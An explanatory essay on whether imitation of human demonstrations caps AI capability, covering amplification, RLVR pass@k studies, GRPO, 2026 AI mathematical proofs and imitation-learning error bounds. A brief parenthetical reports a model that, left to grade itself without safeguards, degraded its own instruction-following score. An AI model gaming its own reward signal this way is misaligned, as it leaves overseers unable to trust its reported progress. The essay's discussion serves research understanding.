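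This shows that the training keeps pushing a model to improve after it reaches human ability, but not that any model will reach that point. A real network performs a limited amount of computation per token, and Yudkowsky agrees that GPT models won't factor large numbers. Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also objected to his statement that their task is "harder than being an actual human". One pointed out that being human has no upper limit of difficulty either, and that Yudkowsky retreated in the comments to the weaker claim that being human is not enough to do the prediction task. That weaker claim is true and is enough to support the argument.

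The bigger difficulty is getting the skill out. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows you so well that she can guess which mistakes you will make. She isn't as error-prone as you are, but when she plays you, she makes your mistakes. In the same way, a chess model might understand a position perfectly and still output a blunder, because it correctly predicts that a 1,000-rated player would blunder there. There are signs of such hidden knowledge in ChessFormer. When Zhang and colleagues mapped its internal states, positions with similar winning chances tended to lie close together. But to use this knowledge, someone has to ask for the right thing. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, a model that one can ask for a higher score than any recording achieved. It needs recordings labelled with their scores, though, so it brings a reward back in. (Ranking the recordings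 from worst to best is another way to supply such information.)

When text records human choices, the predictor argument does not by itself show that a copy can pass any of the yardsticks, because a faithful prediction of people performs as people do. A predictor could pass even the last yardstick if the text records facts. For example, a perfect predictor of the list of primes would factor numbers that no human can. In such cases, however, the correct continuation comes from arithmetic or a laboratory, and the person only wrote it down. Learning from such text resembles AlphaFold's training on measured protein structures more than copying an expert. This is compatible with Silver and Sutton's view that the signal has to come from somewhere other than human judgment, but it counts against the narrower claim that the signal has to be a reward.

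### More time and more copies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, has defended imitation on different grounds. He argues that an imitator is no worse off than a reward-trained agent in a situation that no demonstrator faced, though people often assume the imitator would be lost. The agent has to work out which actions would earn reward there, and the imitator has to work out what the expert would do. These problems look about equally hard, and the same kinds of network could tackle both. An imitator can also plan. A faithful copy of a warehouse manager, for example, would calculate and compare layouts because the manager does.

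He is probably right about the first encounter with a new situation. But once learning starts, an agent with a task reward can practise, while the imitator needs either new demonstrations or an accurate copy of the way the expert learns. A mathematician who takes up a new field spends months on it, and her brain changes as she learns. A copy with fixed weights can build only on the notes in its context, and researchers disagree about how far that can take it. Even if the copy generalised as well as the expert, it would only be her equal, so this argument defends imitation without showing that a copy can outperform the expert.

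Christiano's other argument does explain how a copy could outperform the expert. A copy of a person can run faster or for longer than the person, and a developer can make a thousand copies and have them work together. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this into a training method with "no external reward function". A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Supervised learning then trains the model to predict the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

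Suppose the person has time to add only two numbers. With two assistants who can each add two, she can add four, since each assistant takes a pair and she adds their results. Once the model has learned to add four numbers directly, two copies of it let her add eight. After ten rounds, she can add up to 2,048 numbers in the time she would need to add two. Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could learn complex behaviour in algorithmic problems, where this kind of splitting works well.

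Many copies working together can outperform the best demonstrator under a fixed time limit, and if the best person alive supplies the demonstrations, they can outperform any individual person. Together they can do roughly what a very large and patient organisation of such people could do. But each step must be very accurate. Adding 2,048 numbers takes 2,047 additions, and if each one were right 99% of the time, the total would be right about once in a billion attempts. Voting at each step would help a lot if the copies made different mistakes, but copies of one person are likely to share that person's misconceptions.

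Not every problem is this easy to split up. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines copies of a clever agent that knows little mathematics, each running for one day. One copy may learn some algebra in that time, but he doubts that copies working one after another could ever invent advanced mathematics, because none would run long enough to understand it. Christiano accepted that this was a legitimate difficulty.

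Christiano has his own doubts about direct copying. In *Against mimicry*, an essay from his blog that also appears on Arbital, he describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Because the person never stacks that slowly, many measures of resemblance rate failing every time as the robot's best imitation. Under reverse KL divergence, for example, where lower means closer, constant failure scores 3.0 because the person fails one time in twenty, while even an occasional slow success makes the divergence infinite.

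The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which no demonstration shows. The problem is less severe for language models, which produce the same tokens as people do, but no real copy is exact. Christiano suggested falling back on maximising either an outcome or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduced the intended behaviour. He called this a sensible response, and the only one that anyone really understood at the time.

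## The case that reward mostly selects what imitation already taught

Developers of language models now do roughly what Christiano suggested. They train a model to imitate human text, then reward it for outcomes. In mathematics and programming, the usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the task reward comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an output is correct, for instance by running generated code against tests.

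Everyone agrees that RLVR raises test scores a lot, but they disagree about what the reward adds. Sceptics say that the base model, before any reinforcement learning, could already solve nearly all of these problems occasionally, and that the reward only makes it do so more often. If they are right, imitation still sets the limit on what the model can solve, and the reward only helps the model reach that limit. This argument therefore compares the trained model with the base model given many attempts, rather than with a person.

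### What the base model can do in 256 tries

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the sceptics' case with a measure known as pass@k: the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate the value for one problem, they sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and work out how likely a random k of them would be to include a correct one:

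pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If two of eight answers are right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 1% of its attempts. After training, it solves one on half of its attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, but its pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. The trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer, even though it can now solve only one of the two problems.

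Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They gave the same problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images to base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and to versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

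They also ran their own training, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested the model on 821 others:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

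These numbers support a milder conclusion than Yue and colleagues' claim that base models consistently perform better. After 150 steps, pass@256 has hardly moved. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three finished slightly above the base model on the new problems, and all six did on an easier set, MATH500. The clear losses come later, as accuracy on the training problems rises far above accuracy on new ones. That looks at least partly like ordinary overfitting to the 2,000 training problems.

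More strikingly, the trained model solved almost no individual problems in these tests that the base model missed. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model missed only one of those.

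Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In five of the six AIME cases they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. In one solution, to a problem about the possessions of 900 residents of a town, the model gets a negative number of people, writes that this is impossible, and after another failed attempt reaches the right answer, 73. Yue and colleagues picked this solution by hand from 2,048 samples, but it shows that a model can check its own work to some extent before any reinforcement learning. Guessing is also a poor explanation for the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

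A model trained only by imitation needs a verifier to perform at its pass@256 level, because 256 conflicting answers to a hard problem are no use until something picks out the right one. In these experiments the verifier does that, and it is the same kind of verifier that supplies the reward in training. The fair comparison is between an imitation-trained model that gets a verifier when it runs and one that got a verifier during training. The first often solves as many problems or more, but it uses 256 times as much compute.

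### Groups in which every attempt fails

Why would a reward fail to extend what the model can solve? Part of the answer lies in the algorithm. Most RLVR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each problem and weights each one by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

This is the self-grading loop from earlier with one more step, the division. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If no answer in the group is right, every attempt still gets an advantage of zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these zero-advantage groups. They point out that such groups are most likely on problems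 at the edge of the model's ability, the ones it would have to learn from to get further.

This explains why the model gains little on the hardest problems, but not why it would lose some that it could solve before. Yue and colleagues attribute the loss to starting from a pretrained model. In Go or Atari, a program can begin by playing at random because there are few moves to choose from. There are so many possible texts, however, that nearly any answer far from what the base model usually writes is nonsense and earns no reward. Training then raises the probability of correct answers that resemble the base model's usual output and lowers the probability of departures from it. Human text, which made the first success possible in the previous sections, here also keeps the search close to what the base model already produces.

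Zero-advantage groups show that progress on hard problems can be slow, but they do not prove that the base model's limit is permanent. Although such a group teaches the model nothing directly about its problem, training on other problems updates the same network. If the model gets better at algebra on easier problems, it may occasionally solve a problem it had always failed, and the reward can then train it on that problem too.

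### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's good answers more frequent, other methods should be able to get the same improvement from the base model without any reward. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried several such methods in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and a copy they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, GRPO training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

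Their most informative intervention runs both models side by side and compares their most likely next tokens at each position. Where these match, the base model writes the next token as usual. Where they differ, the trained model supplies the token, and the base model continues from there. The trained model supplies about 4% of the tokens.

| How the answers were written | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
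| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, sharpened at selected positions | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model with 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

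Borrowing 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovers 90.5% of the gain in pass@1, and borrowing a single word recovers 35%. The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright, I have this problem", and that opening seems to make the base model work more carefully, in a way it had already learned from its training text. These results are the study's best evidence that reward mostly selects what imitation already taught.

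The sharpening result, however, counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' claim, in which reward only amplifies what the base model already prefers. To sharpen the base model, Zhang, Lu and colleagues sampled whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so that answers the model already favoured became much more common. This resembles the low-temperature sampling that made ChessFormer better than the players it learned from. Sharpening brought no consistent gain on AIME. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of what reinforcement learning had added, across three models. The sampler may partly explain the shortfall, since it nearly doubled the share of answers that never reached a conclusion.

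The base model wrote 96% of each successful hybrid answer, so most of the skill of carrying out a line of reasoning came from imitation. But the extra correct answers came from the trained model's choices. It supplied the other 4%, about 250 tokens in a 6,200-token answer, and each one changed what the base model wrote next. These choices are also hard to reproduce with a simple rule. Three-quarters of the substitutions in one sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, and making the base model write "Wait" more often, as the trained model does, more than halved its accuracy. The trained model's advantage seems to come from pausing to check at the right moments, along with many small preferences that nobody has yet disentangled.

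The study also reproduces the finding of Yue and colleagues on a newer model. The model trained with reinforcement learning led the base model by about nine points at one attempt and five at 128, but the lead was gone at 256, where the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. The hybrid solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model, though its lead over the base model narrowly missed significance. This is some evidence against the view that reward can only teach at the expense of variety, because the hybrid kept most of the accuracy while losing less variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have reached.

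### Training past the base model's limit

Several groups say that RLVR can extend what a model can solve if it is run properly. The best-known reply is *ProRL* (2025), which Cai and colleagues cite as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training has this effect. But longer training can't be enough by itself, because tripling the number of steps made pass@256 worse in the table from Yue and colleagues. A longer run probably also needs more varied problems and some way to stop the model from settling too early on a few kinds of answer.

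Other replies rely on results from too few attempts. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models of seven to nine billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base versions as the number of attempts rose to 16, the most it tested, and takes this as a sign of new reasoning patterns. But Qwen3-4B led by eight points at 16 attempts and had no lead at 256.

The curriculum study by Cai and colleagues is a more serious reply, because it starts from the zero-advantage problem and does go up to 256 attempts. Each round of their method has three steps:

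1. Sample 256 answers to each training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
2. Pick 20 problems, ten that the model only just solves and ten that it only just fails, and fine-tune it on a teacher model's worked solutions to them.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on problems from a suitable range of difficulty.

After three rounds of curriculum training on each of five models, pass@256 on AIME and MATH500 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models. With plain RLVR, it fell by 0.5 points. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts. Unsolved cases fell by 188, so the trained models must also have failed on 38 that the base models could solve.

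Cai and colleagues show that about 60 worked solutions from a teacher, aimed at the right problems, can get reinforcement learning improving again after it has stalled. But those solutions are demonstrations, so the result is poor evidence that reward alone takes a model past the base model's limit. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of choosing better problems, because the curriculum models had both and the plain models had neither.

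The better evidence for reward comes from the plain RLVR runs, whose results vary widely around their average of −0.5. Plain RLVR cut one Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%. That gain was slightly larger than the one from the curriculum and required no teacher. Across the three tests, Qwen3-8B gained 14 points from reward alone.

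That would refute the strong form of the sceptics' claim if the base scores were not strangely low. In this study Qwen3-8B answers 20% of MATH500 problems correctly at the first attempt, whereas Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 76% for the base version of that model. If many of the failures were answers that ran out of space or had the wrong format, some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer properly rather than from getting better at mathematics.

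### When demonstrations leave little for reward to add

The comparison so far has been between a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning, but a developer with a budget has to choose between buying demonstrations and paying for the model's own attempts at tasks. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured what each contributes on the same tasks.

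They built a benchmark in which a model has to diagnose faults in failed AI training runs from configuration files and logs. A program grades each answer and gives partial credit. The demonstrations were 1,200 correct answers from the program that generates the tasks. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the scores are out of 100:

| | Hard tasks | Tasks with unfamiliar wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
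| Starting model | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Demonstrations only | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 83.0 | 85.8 |

On the hard tasks chosen in advance for the comparison, reinforcement learning added 0.22 points to what the demonstrations had achieved, too little to distinguish from zero. On the unfamiliar tasks, it added 0.33 points, which was barely statistically significant.

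Sagtani and Garg suggest an explanation that again involves zero-advantage groups. After fine-tuning, the model's remaining mistakes were mostly consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it had not mastered, three separate answers earned exactly the same partial score. When every answer in a group scores 0.7, all the advantages are zero, just as when every answer scores 0.

This is a good argument for trying demonstrations first when they are cheap, but it has little bearing on whether imitation limits how good an agent can become. The expert here is a program that is always right, so a perfect copy would score 100, and no method could exceed the demonstrator. The model stopped at 83 because it had not finished learning from the expert. The reinforcement learning was also very small in scale, at 60 steps and fewer than 8,000 attempts, and the whole study cost $8.69 in computing. Reward has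 more room to improve on imitation where the available expert is mediocre.

Marsili and Gkixoari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, describe such a case. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about the size and position of objects in photographs by writing short programs that call vision tools. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, judged most aspects of each attempt. On Omni3D-Bench, a test of three-dimensional reasoning, Gemini itself scored 37.1 with the same tools, and Qwen3-8B started at 37.5. A faithful copy of Gemini's programs would therefore have gained nothing. Reinforcement learning on Gemini's verdicts took the smaller model to 43.9. The comparison is indirect, because 37.1 is the score of the model one would have copied and not that of a trained copier. The test also had only 100 questions, and on four of the seven other benchmarks the score moved by a point or less. Still, it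 shows how a reward can win. A judge can recognise a better program than the ones it writes. (The judge has to be kept apart from the learner, or at least kept honest. When Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, let a model grade itself without safeguards, its score on a test of following instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.)

Copying can also expand the range of problems a model can solve where reward has failed to. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained by supervised fine-tuning on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts, which none of their reinforcement learning runs had done. They conclude that copying a stronger teacher can introduce new ways of reasoning and that current RLVR cannot. But DeepSeek-R1 owes much of its skill to large-scale reinforcement learning. The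 student copied solutions that reward had helped produce, so the result is better evidence of how easily one model can learn such skill from another than of where the skill comes from.

### Proofs that nobody had published

All these experiments used fairly small models and problems with known answers. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that had no published proof to imitate, and these proofs are a much harder test of the view that reward mostly selects what imitation already taught.

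In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The new proof covers every dimension and relies mainly on an auxiliary equation that the model constructed. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

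In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers.

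Judged by theorems proved, local smoothing passes even the last of the four yardsticks, the best human alive. The Riemann hypothesis is a slightly less clear case because Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking it, and if it holds up, a person has proved the hypothesis too. Either way, a system trained on human text can do more than repeat what people have already done.

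It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to reward. A proof like this depends on at least four things: what the model learned from human mathematics, what reinforcement learning added, how much the model searched when it ran, and how people chose and steered the work.

The companies' statements about training help only a little. In May a model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. Yue and colleagues call large-scale RLVR the key driver behind reasoning models, so reward almost certainly played a part. But we can't tell from "general-purpose" what the rewards were, or how the base model would have done on the same problem.

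Large-scale search explains some of the results, but it can't explain all of them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That is something like pass@k with a very large k. In early October, however, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average effort at three hours of ordinary computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, which rules out the use of thousands of agents. Most of what made those proofs possible must already have been in the trained model.

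After OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared, people gave some of the same problems to models that were already on the market. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, relays a report that two of these models also proved the existence of nonsofic groups, one of the ten results, in an ordinary chat window. This suggests that the older models already had the ability and nobody had thought to ask for it, which fits the sceptics' view. But the older models were not base models either, so the report doesn't show what imitation alone would have achieved.

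AI proofs also show signs of borrowing from human work. Anthropic presented an August result on the zeros of the Riemann function as an example of Claude extending mathematicians' ideas. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* argues that a passage in one of OpenAI's proofs is so close to a decade-old paper, which OpenAI does not cite, that the model must have learned it from there. Neither point is surprising, since human mathematicians also build on older papers. A proof can be new as a whole even if every technique in it is familiar.

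The sceptics could therefore say that the base model contained all the pieces and that training or search merely selected the right combination. Even if so, that selection can make long proofs achievable when the base model would almost never finish them. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 correct decisions in a row and the base model gets each one right 99% of the time. It will finish about once in 23,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 99.9%, the model will finish 37% of the time. With 10,000 decisions, the base model's chance is less than one in 10^43, too low for any feasible amount of sampling, while the trained model still succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. Real systems can notice and repair their mistakes, so the actual gap is smaller, but it still favours the trained model. Yue and colleagues themselves remark that with an astronomical number of attempts even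 random typing would produce a correct solution, and only in that sense does the base model already contain a proof it would produce once in 10^43 attempts.

Short competition problems can hide this effect, because a few hundred attempts are enough to make up for a model's unreliability. So the pass@256 experiments and the proofs of 2026 don't contradict each other. Reward may add few ideas to a small model and still enable a large one to carry an argument through thousands of steps.

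It is still unclear whether reward also supplies ideas. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two fields. The proof that has since appeared is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either. An AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, may be more informative. Human experts have already worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The closest thing so far to an identifiable new idea is the auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof. To find out whether reward was responsible for it, a laboratory would have to give the base model the same problem, with the same number of attempts and the same checker.

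## How finite demonstrations limit a copying learner

A copying learner can fall short of its expert because it has too few demonstrations. More demonstrations can close that gap, but surpassing the expert requires a different remedy, because even a perfect copy only equals the expert. Suppose an expert driver scores 80 points out of 100 on a course, and a clone trained on a few hundred of her runs scores 75. More demonstrations could recover the missing 5 points. The other 20 are lost to the driver's own mistakes, which a perfect clone would repeat.

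### How one mistake leads to more

Developers usually measure a clone's error rate in situations that the expert visited. Once the clone is driving, though, its own actions determine what it sees next. If it turns slightly too far, the car ends up near the verge, where the expert never went. The clone has no examples to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple way to work out the cost. Suppose a task has T steps, the clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and after its first mistake it earns nothing more. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives

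expected loss = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1)

which is never more than εT². With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, about 9.5% of runs contain a mistake, and the expected loss is 4.9 steps:

| Steps, T | Loss if a mistake costs one step (εT) | Loss if the first mistake ends the run | Upper bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss, because the learner has more chances to make a mistake and more steps to lose after one.

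Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that if a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most εT². In some tasks, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

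### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

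The expert's answers show the learner how to recover from mistakes, but how much this helps depends on how bad a single mistake is. Let u be the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the learner takes the first step of a run and the expert does the rest, then that the learner takes the first two steps, and so on until the learner takes every step. Each extra step by the learner loses reward only if it disagrees with the expert there, and then by at most u. If the learner disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of the T steps in its own runs, it therefore loses at most uTε per run on average compared with the expert.

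If the expert can straighten the car within three steps, u is about 3, and with T = 100 and ε = 0.001 the bound falls from 10 to 0.3. The bound is 10 again if a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, because the expert has no correction to teach and u is about 100.

The ε in this bound is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which may be harder to reduce than its error rate in those the expert reaches. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training. Still, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method for reducing compounding errors. But DAgger is a form of imitation, so a learner that agrees perfectly with the expert only matches her score.

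### What a given number of demonstrations can guarantee

These bounds take the error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how small any method can make the loss with N demonstrations. They consider tasks with a fixed set of S states, where nothing learned in one state carries over to another. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees.

The learner can err in states that happen to be missing from the recordings. If the expert is in some state with probability p at a given step, all N recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of being in that state and having no example of it is p(1 − p)^N, which is at most about 0.37/N. Summing over S states gives an error rate of at most 0.37 × S/N, and substituting that into the εT² bound gives a loss of order ST²/N.

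For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, their results are as follows. The last column is for 1,000 states and 100 steps, ignoring constant factors:

| What the learner has | Guaranteed loss, in order of size | Demonstrations for a loss of one step |
|---|---|---|
| N recordings | ST²/N | 10 million |
| N attempts of its own, with the expert answering questions | ST²/N | 10 million |
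| N recordings and full knowledge of how actions change the state | ST^1.5/N | 1 million |

No method can improve on the first two rows in the worst case. For the third row, Rajaraman and colleagues prove only that no method can do better than ST/N, so the true requirement is between 100,000 and 1 million.

Surprisingly, letting the learner question the expert doesn't help. This is compatible with DAgger's guarantee because in the worst case mistakes are unrecoverable, so u, the most reward a single mistake can lose, is close to T, the number of steps in an episode. Knowing how the world responds to actions does help, because the learner can then copy the expert wherever it has a recording and elsewhere choose actions that lead it to visit each state about as often as the expert does.

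### Cloning without the penalty for length

Neural networks do carry over what they learn from one situation to another, and this makes the outlook for cloning much better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the usual log loss. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

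8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / N

R is the most reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose a task ends in success or failure, so R = 1, and the learner chooses among a million policies. With 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner's success rate is within 14 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

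Foster and colleagues get this result by counting whole runs instead of steps. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the learner and the expert go through the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, so the calculation needs no separate term for the shift to unfamiliar situations. A run with a disagreement loses at most R. The log losses of a run's steps add up to the log loss of the whole run, so training reduces the share of runs with any disagreement, roughly in proportion to 1/N.

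This does not refute the εT² bound. In effect, a longer demonstration contains more information, so the error rate per step falls as T grows. The proof needs several conditions:

- The learner's set of policies must include the expert's. If even the best available policy errs on a fraction of steps, the loss from those errors can again grow with T.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with T. If the task also pays at every step, the T² returns, as in the results of Rajaraman and colleagues.
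- R must stay fixed as tasks get longer. If each step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T.
- The expert must be deterministic. With an expert who varies her choices, the loss generally shrinks only with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

The expert does not have to be any good, since the guarantee is only about matching her.

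The formula describes how the loss scales but is a poor guide to its size. By a crude count, a network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent so many policies that the bound guarantees nothing until there are nearly 180 million demonstrations. In experiments, far fewer were enough. Foster and colleagues cloned experts for a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. They lengthened the runs from 50 steps to 500 for the robot and 300 for the game, scaling total reward to stay the same, and the shortfall did not grow. It did grow with length in a task where a language model has to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex expert.

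In these tests, each clone had the same network architecture as its expert, so the first condition held by design. But a human expert may act on things she feels or remembers that the camera doesn't record, and then no policy based on the camera can match her exactly.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, letting the learner question the expert cannot improve on their guarantee in general, even when mistakes are recoverable. But they construct cases in which questions help greatly. In one, the expert's first move follows a complicated pattern, and the second move can correct any first move. A learner that can ask questions can skip the pattern and learn the correction, while one with only recordings has to learn the pattern.

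### Experts who slip

Language models often learn more from a teacher that scores their own answers than from answers the teacher wrote, even when student and teacher share an architecture. This is odd if plain cloning is nearly optimal. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suggest that noise explains it. They assume that the expert makes random errors on some fraction of steps, and that the learner's goal is to do as well as the expert would without those errors.

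Suppose the expert slips on 20% of steps and a solution takes 30 steps. Only about one recorded solution in 800 is free of slips, and the rest continue from a wrong intermediate result. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A learner does much better if it can follow its own best guess, without added noise, and ask the expert about the situations it reaches. The expert's slips then affect individual answers but don't divert the solution, and the learner can average them out. The number of rounds it needs grows only roughly as the square of the number of steps.

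In experiments on modular addition and school maths problems, a training method based on this theory clearly beat plain cloning when the teacher was noisy and did about as well when it was not. Such a learner can score higher on the task reward than the recorded demonstrations without training on any reward. Like low-temperature sampling, it removes the teacher's random mistakes but not its consistent ones.

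### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The guarantees above count how often the learner's action equals the expert's. That makes sense for chess moves and tokens, but it counts a steering angle of 3.2001 degrees as an error when the expert chose 3.2, so a nearly perfect driver would be marked wrong every time. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) instead measured the distance between the actions and found that tiny errors can grow exponentially.

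In a simplified version of one of their examples, any deviation from the centre of a track grows by 10% per step. In one possible world the deviation stays on the same side, and in another it switches sides every step. The recordings all run exactly along the centre, so the learner can't tell from them which world it is in. A correction that cancels the deviation in one world makes it worse in the other, and no fixed correction in proportion to the deviation keeps growth below 10% in both. At 10% growth, an initial error of 0.001 reaches about 14 after 100 steps.

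Their main theorem concerns systems that look much safer because deviations die out if the learner does nothing. It covers "simple" policies, which react smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and add the same random noise, if any, in every state. In the worst case, such a policy's error when it acts for T steps is about 1.05^T times its error on the expert's data, up to a cap. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of 131. If the system itself is unstable, the factor can be 2^T for any policy, or about 1,000 over ten steps.

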